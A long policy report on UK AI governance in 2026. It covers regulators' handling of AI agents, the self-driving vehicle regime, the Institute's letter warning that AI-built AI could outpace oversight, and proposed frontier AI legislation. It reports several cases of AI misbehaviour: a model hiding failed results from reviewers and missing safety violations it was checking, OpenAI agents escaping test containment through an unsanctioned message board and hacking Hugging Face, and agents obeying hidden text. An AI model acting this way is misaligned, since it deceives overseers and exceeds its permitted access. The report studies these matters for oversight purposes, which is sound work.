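One mistaken payment can raise questions under financial, data protection and consumer law at once. The regulators discuss such overlaps in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom set up in 2020 and the FCA joined in 2021. The Bank of England is not a member. The forum has no legal powers. Its members can publish joint advice and agree on who will lead, but each must act under its own legislation.

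In March 2026 the forum published a paper on agents. According to Financial Institutions News, the members agreed that existing law applies to agents. They also warned that agents might make mistakes with severe consequences, and that a lack of transparency could make it harder to comply with consumer, contract and data protection law. dig.watch's *The future of agentic AI*, however, concludes from the paper that agents expose "gaps that sector-based regulation was not built to address". The householder's case supports both views, because several laws apply to her payment but none makes clear who must refund it.

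The paper said most agents needed close supervision and handled only a few steps. By the autumn the regulators had to deal with products that did more. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, set out how existing law applies to personal agents and what each member was doing. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a joint letter to the Chancellor, the culture and business secretaries and the AI minister. Before July, one technology secretary would have handled much of what concerned the last three.

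According to the letter, firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). A company can tell one regulator about a product while another learns of it from the press. Meta's different answers to the ICO and the FCA, which became public over the following fortnight, fit that description.

Tom Loosemore, who helped set up the Government Digital Service, thinks the regulators are ahead of ministers. He knew of no senior figure in government who had published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. The lack of a government position matters because the regulators' work is mostly about consumers. Someone whose agent enters the wrong income on a benefit claim may lose money she needs for rent, and neither the payment rules nor the Financial Ombudsman would help her.

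### What regulators learn from the Institute

Regulators can act on what the Institute publishes, within their own powers. After the Zero Energy results in December, for example, the Bank of England could ask every large bank how its defences would cope with such an attack. But a regulator must prove that a bank broke a duty before fining it, and a test on a simulated network cannot prove that.

Unpublished findings are harder to share. No Act requires the Institute to send its results to regulators, and its agreements with developers may restrict what it can pass on. The law also limits what confidential information about firms the FCA can disclose, with some exceptions. If the FCA learned from a bank that an agent was behaving strangely, its lawyers would have to check that an exception applied before it gave the Institute the details.

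Developers might also tell the Institute less if a weakness they had disclosed was used months later in an FCA or ICO case. A sensible arrangement would let the Institute warn regulators about a type of failure, such as agents that obey hidden text, without handing over a developer's confidential records. Regulators could then use their own powers to find out which firms had the problem.

Neely reports that in autumn 2026 the ICO questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Institute about recent tests in which agents reportedly got past protections and reached outside systems. The Institute's inclusion was unsurprising, given its own exercise with Mythos 5. The enquiries were continuing in October, and the ICO had not found anyone in breach. They show that a statutory regulator can question the Institute about its own conduct, which MPs had not managed to do that summer.

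### Powers that arrive late

Critics of regulation at the point of use argue that sector regulators see a danger only when it reaches their own sector. Muse is a good example. The FCA could not require a test before Muse launched, because the agent did not yet do anything that needed its permission. The FCA's powers over Meta may grow considerably once Muse can move money, but by then many people will already rely on the agent. And if the same model runs a shopping agent, a banking agent and a medical one, no single regulator sees all three.

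Unlike the Institute, sector regulators can compel companies to act. If a model turns out to obey hidden instructions, the FCA can make a bank show what it has done about the problem, and punish the bank if it has done nothing. The October cyber clause would add powers of investigation, but only after an agent may have compromised a computer system, and sending a payment to the wrong person may not meet that condition.

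The regulators also act earlier than the critics suggest. The CMA obtained changes to Muse's terms before anyone in Britain could use it. The ICO has powers over model training because developers use personal data for it, and it persuaded ten developers to change their practices. But these early powers concern contracts and personal data. None of the regulators licenses AI agents as such, and Meta needed no approval to launch one that stays out of regulated finance.

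The five banks, which have the most to lose, have filled the gap themselves by blocking agents from customers' accounts. This protects customers from losses that the law might leave them to bear, but it also keeps out agents that could find them a better savings rate, which the banks have an obvious interest in preventing. If Meta asks for permission to connect Muse to bank accounts, the FCA will have to decide whether the agent is safe enough to authorise, and the banks will find it much harder to refuse access.

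## Self-driving vehicles: where autonomous AI needs permission

Meta needed no approval to launch Muse in Britain, but a company does need permission to put a driverless taxi on the road. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, lets ministers decide whether a vehicle is fit to drive itself, investigate it when something goes wrong and take it off the road. Most of the Act is not due to take effect until the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can apply to run small driverless services under a pilot scheme.

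### The self-driving test

The Transport Secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it passes the self-driving test in the Act. Its maker must intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and that feature must let it do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or the road in order to step in immediately. A car that steers itself along a motorway fails the test if the driver has to keep watching the road.

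"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Both depend on where and when the vehicle drives. A taxi might meet both standards on city streets in dry weather but not on mountain roads in snow, so each authorisation must specify the places and conditions it covers. An authorisation can apply to a single vehicle or to every vehicle of a type.

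The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), explain that authorisation changes who is legally responsible for how the vehicle behaves. Some vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", who sits in the driver's seat but does not have to watch the road. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, she commits no offence. She must still be fit to drive, and she must take over if the car warns her to. She becomes responsible for the driving again once the time allowed for taking over runs out. Other vehicles, such as driverless taxis, will have no user-in-charge.

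### Who answers for the driving

Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. This company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. It must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the test, so it is responsible if a software update makes the driving worse. Ministers can penalise the company if the vehicle does something that would be a traffic offence if a human driver did it.

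A vehicle without a user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey, such as a taxi stopping on a level crossing. One company could fill both roles.

Ministers can require either company to hand over information or to produce an employee for interview. The employee may work abroad and have no other connection with Britain, and the interview can take place by video. It is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to give false safety information or to withhold safety information that the rules require, even while applying for authorisation. The company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers who agreed to the offence are also guilty of it.

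### The safety standard and how to measure it

Under the Act, ministers must publish a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making the roads safer overall. They cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) includes a draft that sets the standard for self-driving vehicles at the legal minimum, which is that of a careful and competent driver. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence still thought it too low for machines that don't get tired. Industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a higher standard or worked out how to measure one. The government also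 wants to match a draft United Nations regulation that uses almost the same words, so that manufacturers don't face an extra British requirement.

The draft contains ten principles. Vehicles should, for example, obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, take particular care around vulnerable road users and stay within the limits of their design. Assessors would judge these behaviours in simulations, on test tracks and on real roads. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs driving tests, has already worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles.

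The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected it for lack of data. The arithmetic supports that decision. Roughly five people die on British roads for every billion miles driven. By a standard calculation, a fleet would have to cover about 600 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was safer than average. Fifteen taxis each driving 50,000 miles a year would need 800 years. Serious injuries are more common, but a fleet that small would still need decades. The American company Waymo has driven far enough to make such comparisons. The consultation cites Waymo's research, which found 85% fewer serious injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, but American results may not hold on British roads.

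Testing behaviour is practical, but it can miss rare faults. The government reasons that if each vehicle drives like a careful and competent person, the fleet will be as safe as such people. But a software fault can repeat the same mistake, such as misreading a road sign, in every vehicle of the same type, whereas one person's mistake isn't copied to other drivers. The annual report on the fleet's safety, which the Act requires ministers to publish, will therefore be important.

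### What is in force

The table draws on the official text of the Act as it stood on 12 June 2026 and, for the marketing rules, on *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*, an article by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

| Part of the Act | Position |
|---|---|
| Authorisation, operator licences, safety information and penalties | Not in force |
| Legal protection for the user-in-charge | Not in force |
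| Crime of using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight | Not in force |
| Police powers to seize vehicles; incident inspectors | Not in force |
| Advertising terms reserved for authorised vehicles | Rules take effect on 7 January 2027 |
| Permits for automated passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026, except for civil penalties |

The consultation on the safety principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Highways News' *Self-driving vehicles* reports that ministers also planned to consult on the wider rules in the second half of 2026.

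### What the pilots may do now

In June 2025 the Department for Transport announced that companies would be able to run small "taxi- and bus-like" services without a safety driver from spring 2026. Because authorisation does not exist yet, these pilots rely on a mixture of older law and the new permits. UK government guidance describes up to three approvals:

- A vehicle special order, which exempts a vehicle from legal requirements it cannot meet.
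- A listing under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 as a vehicle that can safely drive itself.
- A permit, if the service carries passengers. The DVSA or the Scottish or Welsh ministers issue it.

For the special order, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* lists checks on driving ability, cyber security, software updates and how the company manages its operations. The company must justify each exemption and show what it will do instead to keep people safe, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The UK government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* warns that vehicles built without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to get approval under the current rules, so the first driverless taxis will probably still have a driver's seat.

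A permit specifies the vehicles, the area and the period. It can last up to five years, but Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* gives the length of the first pilot permits as about 12 to 18 months. If the service resembles a taxi, the local taxi licensing authority must consent. The authority has six weeks to reply, and the law treats silence, or a refusal without written reasons, as consent.

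The minister Simon Lightwood (2026) announced the permit rules in April in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, and promised that the safety of these services would be "independently assessed, monitored and enforced". The Act's fines for breaking permit conditions were still not in force in June. The Act also allows a stronger sanction, suspending or withdrawing the permit, in circumstances that regulations set out.

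London's first self-driving taxi service did not go through the permit scheme. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026, after Transport for London (TfL) approved up to 15 cars for a one-year supervised trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). TfL licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must therefore sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and is legally responsible for the whole journey (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). At the time, no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London.

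EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported that the vehicles still had drivers on 1 November. It also reported that the London Assembly's transport committee wanted TfL to issue and withdraw permits itself and to limit fleet sizes once the full rules arrive. TfL can already refuse consent to a taxi-like service, but it cannot withdraw a permit that the DVSA has issued.

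### From application to a serious incident

Suppose that in 2028, with the full regime in force, a developer wants to put 50 driverless taxis on the streets of Leeds. The Vehicle Certification Agency checks the design against technical rules. Officials acting for the Transport Secretary then decide whether it passes the self-driving test for use in Leeds, and at what speeds and in what weather. If it does, they record the authorisation in a public register, naming the developer as the responsible company.

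A local taxi firm obtains the operator's licence. It also applies to the DVSA for a passenger permit, and Leeds City Council gives its consent. If the taxis are likely to affect the emergency services substantially, the DVSA consults those services before granting the permit.

If a self-driving taxi misreads the barriers at some roadworks and seriously injures a cyclist, the operator's staff have to notice the collision, call an ambulance and keep the taxi where it is. Police officers may seize the taxi if they need to prevent further danger or find out who is responsible for it. Unlike the householder whose agent paid a fraudster, the cyclist can claim from the taxi's insurer, which must pay first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

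The Transport Secretary must quickly decide whether the other 49 taxis can keep running. Under the Act, ministers need only suspect that the vehicle no longer passes the test to suspend its authorisation while they investigate. In an urgent case, the suspension takes effect as soon as the developer receives notice, and the developer can argue against it afterwards and appeal to a tribunal. Anyone who knowingly kept the taxis running without a driver would commit a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years, or life if a taxi killed someone.

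An inspector of automated vehicle incidents then looks for the cause. Inspectors are civil servants, and the Act forbids them to assign blame, which should encourage witnesses to speak openly. They can demand records and search premises, normally with a warrant. They can also interview a witness before the police do. The inspector in Leeds might find that the developer had tested the software on very few roadworks, and would report this to the Transport Secretary.

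Other officials look for wrongdoing and order the developer to hand over its test results, which show that simulated taxis hit similar barriers months earlier. If the law required the developer to disclose those results when it applied, withholding them was a crime, and a more serious one because the concealed danger injured someone. A manager who agreed to hide the results could go to prison for up to five years, and an employee who deleted them to deceive officials could go for up to 14. If the developer had broken the rules without committing a crime, ministers could fine it, make it fix the software or order it to compensate the cyclist.

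### What could carry over to frontier models

The disclosure rules would be the easiest part to copy. An AI developer that hid a dangerous test result from the Institute would not face the penalties that a vehicle developer would. Inspectors who do not assign blame would also suit incidents like the agent break-ins of 2026. The power to suspend on suspicion would be the biggest change, because ministers have no power to halt a frontier model.

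The self-driving test would be much harder to adapt to general models. A taxi has one task and a known area to work in, and it can be compared with a careful human driver. A general model has no single task or known area, and no single human standard covers everything it does. The Institute does compare models with human experts, but mostly to find out what a model can do. Matching an expert makes a taxi safer, but it makes a model more dangerous when the expert is a hacker.

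The test would fit some AI agents better than the models behind them. The water company's agent, for example, runs a known set of pumps, and a regulator could compare it with the engineers who used to run them. The regulator could authorise the agent for those pumps alone and suspend it after an incident, but the model behind it would remain available for every other use.

Suspension also depends on knowing where the system is and who controls it. Officials can find 50 taxis in Leeds, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released. A foreign car company accepts British inspection because it wants to operate on British roads, while a foreign AI developer could keep its best model out of Britain. Cars also change slowly enough for the law to keep up, whereas frontier models change much faster. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, finished a four-year review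 of self-driving vehicles in January 2022, and the full regime should arrive almost six years later.

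## The Institute's letter to the Prime Minister, November 2026

Ministers have no power to suspend a frontier model, although they will have that power over self-driving taxis. Institute staff who worry about where AI is heading have to persuade ministers. On Sunday 29 November 2026, the Institute's two directors sent Burnham a four-page letter, and the next afternoon he read parts of it aloud to a committee of MPs.

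### AI that builds AI

Liam Byrne, who questioned Burnham that afternoon, published a transcript with the two passages of the letter that the prime minister read out (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In the first, the directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, told Burnham that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. If the trend goes far enough, AI might build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

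*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the directors cited figures from two companies. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Neither figure measures progress directly. OpenAI's depends on how the company prices its agents' work, and an agent can run up a large bill on an experiment that fails. Anthropic based its estimate on ratings by its own models, as it explained in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Its staff were also still supervising the work. Even if the ratings are rough, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests that Anthropic's research process has changed a great deal.

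The directors wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, test it and monitor what it does, but these steps only make bad behaviour rarer. The directors saw "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

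Automation makes this problem worse. If a developer finishes a model every three months instead of every six, testers have half as long to study each one. People also see less of the work. For example, an engineer who approves a training program that an agent wrote may not know why each part is there. The directors therefore warned, as Faisal reports, that AI systems could take over more of the work and speed it up while people became less able to monitor them.

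They concluded that, if nothing changed, AI might improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, and that serious harm could follow. They said they believed this "though remain highly uncertain", and that it was also highly uncertain how far the automation of AI research would go.

Capabilities could outpace oversight without full recursive self-improvement, even with people involved at every stage, provided that AI speeds up building models more than checking them. This condition is the most doubtful part of the argument, since companies can also use agents to test and monitor other agents, which might let checking keep pace. But the Institute has some evidence against relying on this. Faisal reports that in its evaluation, GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes hid failed results from reviewers and missed known safety violations in transcripts it was checking.

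The Institute is also poorly placed to settle the question. It mostly tests models that are nearly ready for release, and its agreements with developers give it few rights over internal deployment. To find out how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI, it relies largely on what the laboratory chooses to tell it.

### From the letter to the announcement

On Monday 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees and questions the prime minister a few times a year. His office published the letter that afternoon. In the evening it published his two-page letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

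The Prime Minister's announcements that day included a new Cabinet committee and four principles for an international agreement. Governments rarely prepare such things overnight, so the letter cannot have prompted everything he announced. He had already spoken to the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, on the Saturday, the day before the letter was dated. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he asked them what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace of progress worried them and what governments should do. He planned to speak to OpenAI's Sam Altman in the following days.

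Burnham had already set out the international plan in September, when he said that Britain would use its G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). That month he also faced questions in the Commons after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute. He acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

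Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he intervened because of the Institute, talks with other leaders and the laboratories, where some people had told him that governments needed to step in. The Institute had also been briefing him in the days before the letter. Its advice probably helped to change his mind, while the letter itself gave him a technical judgement, signed by officials, that he could quote to MPs and publish the same day.

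The judgement was stated more firmly as it passed from the directors to the public. Burnham read out both of the directors' statements of uncertainty. Between them he added, in his own words, that the prospect of recursive self-improvement seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months", and Reuters attributed those words to the letter. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that his office said the world was "approaching" a dangerous tipping point, while he told the committee "we're at the tipping point". None of this is a serious distortion, but someone who read only the headlines would think the Institute was much surer than it was.

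Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. That would make November's number more than six times the monthly average for that period, although he gave no totals, and some of the rise may have come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. More importantly, the figure concerns people who use AI as a tool, as does the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions a few days earlier. It provides little evidence about whether AI companies can oversee systems that build other systems.

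### The AI Cabinet Committee and the AI Taskforce

Burnham will chair the new AI Cabinet Committee. A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers who make decisions for the whole Cabinet, and those decisions bind every department. His office said this one would "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", so the same ministers will handle both economic growth and the risk of losing control of AI.

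Burnham set up the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce in July. (It is unrelated to Sunak's 2023 taskforce, which became the Institute.) Lord Vallance and his colleagues on the Taskforce direct the government's AI strategy from the Cabinet Office, but they cannot overrule a minister. If the Cabinet Office wanted developers to report dangerous incidents by law, and the Business Secretary thought this would drive them away from Britain, the Taskforce could set out the evidence for each side and the Cabinet committee could make the decision.

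A committee with that authority could repair some of the damage from the July reorganisation, which divided AI and cyber security between departments. It could also decide who takes charge when an AI agent causes serious harm, which the government left undecided in October. The Prime Minister's Office did not name the other members in its announcement or explain how the committee would work with the Taskforce.

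### Four guardrails for a Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. He proposed four guardrails as a starting point:

- Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Transparency: developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
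- Independent verification: outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI for good: AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The Institute's letter shows how demanding the first of these is. If nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend, no frontier developer can fully meet it. A strict reading would require halting frontier development until researchers solve that problem. Burnham did not propose a halt, and he presumably meant something closer to good monitoring and a reliable way to shut a system down. The negotiators will have to specify whether they mean the strict version or the looser one.

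Burnham went further on verification in front of MPs than his office did in writing, suggesting that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". These experts could watch a lab use AI to build AI, which the Institute's pre-release tests do not cover. But companies guard their research methods closely, and experts who depend on a lab for workspace and system access may find it awkward to publish unfavourable findings about it.

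The last guardrail would be difficult for developers of open-weight models to follow. Burnham told the committee that developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors", which they cannot do with a model that anyone can download. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so China would be agreeing to restrict something its own developers do well.

The Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December, about two weeks after the announcement. The Prime Minister's Office described them as "for discussion". A technical standard could give the guardrails some substance, for example by specifying how long testers should have with a model or what a company must include in an incident report. The United States will hand the G20 presidency to Britain in Miami, and Britain will host the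 next summit in Manchester in November 2027. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long to act.

The G20 cannot enforce agreements. Its declarations are political promises, like the one at Bletchley Park, so each government would have to turn the compact into rules for its own companies.

Burnham also offered the Institute's expertise to other countries. A government with no testing staff could ask for help assessing an AI system before its hospitals used it, and might then view the compact more favourably. The Institute can help freely with open-weight models. It cannot pass on an unreleased model that a developer has let it test, so other countries would get its methods and advice but not its access to such models. The offer will also take up the time of scientists who sometimes have only days to test a new model.

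### Reactions

President Trump was the compact's most obvious opponent. In September, before Burnham spoke, he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", ABC News reported. He has made winning the AI race against China a national priority. From that point of view, the compact might slow American companies to guard against a danger that the Institute itself calls highly uncertain. Burnham seems to have had this in mind when he told MPs that the laboratories lacked "guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase".

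The warning was arguably overdrawn. The directors relied partly on figures from companies that benefit when investors believe their AI is improving itself. Burnham mixed up cyber crime and loss of control, and two days later his AI minister, Narayan, added to the confusion by advising people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against cyber attacks (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). That may be good advice for someone whose bank goes offline, but it has nothing to do with AI that builds AI. Burnham insisted he did not want to alarm anyone and spent part of his evidence on what AI could do for health research and productivity.

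The directors said that loss of oversight could happen on the current course, and that nobody had good evidence that existing safeguards would hold. They did not claim that it was likely. Their uncertainty is a weaker objection than it first appears, because a government can sensibly prepare for such a danger before anyone can put a probability on it. It is harder to say how much the government should give up to do so.

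Other commentators doubted that Burnham could deliver. Writing for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argued in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain could lead on global guardrails through the G20 but needed the United States and China to join. On 4 December, the Greek news site Enikos summarised Politico's reporting of American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, disagreements within the government and a very tight timetable. The Enikos headline referred to a "coalition of the willing". An agreement among willing countries would be easier to reach, but it would do little about the danger described in the letter if the countries with the leading laboratories stayed out.

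Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek an international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from MPs for stronger domestic oversight. Byrne told Burnham that the four principles were "really good to hear", then asked whether the laboratories would follow them. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence.

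Byrne was apparently referring to METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to keep research methods secret, but the removal leaves the public unable to check the development that most worried the Institute's directors. Under the second guardrail, a company could presumably do the same again.

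### Requests and requirements

Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation. His office announced no new commitment from any developer. By contrast, MPs on Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had listed gaps in the law 12 days earlier in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

| Guardrail | What the government offered on 30 November | Related gap on the MPs' list |
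|---|---|---|
| Control | A principle for the G20 to discuss | No power to stop a dangerous system |
| Transparency | A request to companies | No mandatory incident reporting |
| Independent verification | The Institute's expertise, if companies want it | No statutory power to get access to models |
| AI for good | A principle for the G20 to discuss | Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |

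The legislation Burnham did promise was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which he said the government would amend to commit ministers to reviewing whether its rules should also cover government services. The Bill deals mainly with organisations that could be attacked. The announcement included no requirement for developers to tell the Institute how much of their next model was built by AI.

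The Institute's closeness to the prime minister clearly helped it. It sent the letter on a Sunday and the prime minister quoted it in Parliament the next day, which few research bodies could expect. But this kind of influence depends on the prime minister's willingness to listen, and his office chose when to release the letter. No law requires the government to publish or answer the Institute's advice, so a minister who found the same advice inconvenient could have left it unpublished.

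The laboratories have even more freedom. Amodei and Hassabis took Burnham's calls, and they have commercial and diplomatic reasons to stay on good terms with him. But if either company decided that a rival was about to overtake it, it could give more of its research to AI agents the next day without telling anyone in Britain or breaking any British law on AI safety.

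## Proposals to put frontier AI oversight into law, 2024 to 2026

Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised a law on the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026 it had not introduced one, and a committee of MPs had just published a list of ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

### The promised bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans for Parliament, repeated the aim but did not name a bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would follow in 2025. The legislation would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the Institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

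In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying the bill to stay aligned with the new Trump administration. By the summer Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also cover the use of copyright works to train AI. That tied a fairly narrow safety measure to a bitter dispute between technology companies and the creative industries. By November the bill was not expected until mid-2026, according to Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025).

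The session that opened with the 2026 King's Speech brought no frontier AI bill either. In a Lords debate on 4 June, a peer complained that ministers were legislating on cyber security but had "hesitated" over AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer thought governments were reluctant to act partly because private companies, rather than state laboratories, were developing AI. The peer added that Britain also feared harming growth and pointed to Europe as a warning.

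Andy Burnham's arrival in July did not revive the bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability), because it lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country.

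John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated English law. A developer can lawfully train on material that it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but it has probably not committed a crime. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the training of an image generator but dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Copyright law therefore gives companies a reason to train their models abroad, without giving British officials a way to check the results.

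Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, a private member's bill that would create an AI authority to co-ordinate the existing regulators. It passed the Lords in 2024 but fell when the general election was called, and he reintroduced it in 2025. Private member's bills rarely become law without the government's support.

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, called for a new AI law and an oversight body covering the whole supply chain (Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), deals mainly with discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. One of its 20 recommendations would place due diligence duties on developers as well as on the organisations that use their systems (Rijo (2026),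 in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). An employer who buys a recruitment tool may have no way to find out why the model inside it marks down certain applicants, while the developer has a better chance of doing so.

### Ten gaps

Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused on frontier models. On 13 October it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The Institute appeared on the final panel with senior government officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

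The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* five weeks later, on 18 November. The committee, which had seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat members, praised the Institute's work but pointed out that the Institute was not a regulator. It wrote that voluntary co-operation did not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". It concluded that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable.

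The committee made recommendations on all ten gaps. It also wanted a strategy that combined targeted regulation, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Laws in other fields and countries show what filling each gap might involve.

#### Defining unacceptable harm

British law does not define how much risk from a frontier model is too much, though other safety regimes have limits. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, has long treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as roughly the most an industrial site should impose on a member of the public.

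Nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A law could instead set limits on capabilities, for example by requiring special safeguards for any model that can take over a well-defended network unaided. The Institute can test for that capability. Until Parliament or ministers set such limits, each company chooses its own.

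#### Access to models

A legal right of access must first specify which models it covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶. For the main stage of training a typical language model, a common estimate of the total is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

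Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds both thresholds. But training methods improve. If the computing needed to reach the same ability halved each year, it would fall to 3 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, well below California's threshold. A British law would therefore have to either let ministers change the threshold or base it partly on what a model can do.

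The law would also have to specify what testers get. If the duty were vague, a company could comply by offering the public version of a model for an afternoon. The Institute needs a version without safeguards, enough computing power to run long tests, and several weeks if possible. Under the EU Act, the European Commission can demand access to evaluate a general-purpose model and fine a company that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

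#### Checking safety claims

Developers publish long reports on their own safety testing, which outsiders often have to take on trust. Parliament could require an independent check, much as company law requires most large companies to have their accounts audited. The auditor would need a right to see the test records and protection from dismissal for an unwelcome finding.

The committee sees a business opportunity for Britain in exporting AI assurance. But a firm that sells assurance to developers has a commercial reason not to upset them. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, which is partly why a regulator oversees them.

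#### Use inside the company

Tests before release come too late to prevent some of the worst failures. In July 2026, before any question of a public launch arose, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, described the incident in a House of Commons letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

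The committee's heading for this gap refers to "enforceable containment" and covers both training and internal deployment. A law would have to apply earlier, for example from the end of training or from the day staff first use the model for their own work. It might require the developer to tell the Institute that the model exists, keep it on a closed network and record what it does.

Requiring information is easier than enforcing containment. California already makes large developers send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Enforcing containment requires inspections, and most of the computers in question are in the United States. Britain could inspect Google DeepMind's London offices, but the company might respond by moving sensitive work to California. This is probably the hardest of the ten gaps for Britain to close alone.

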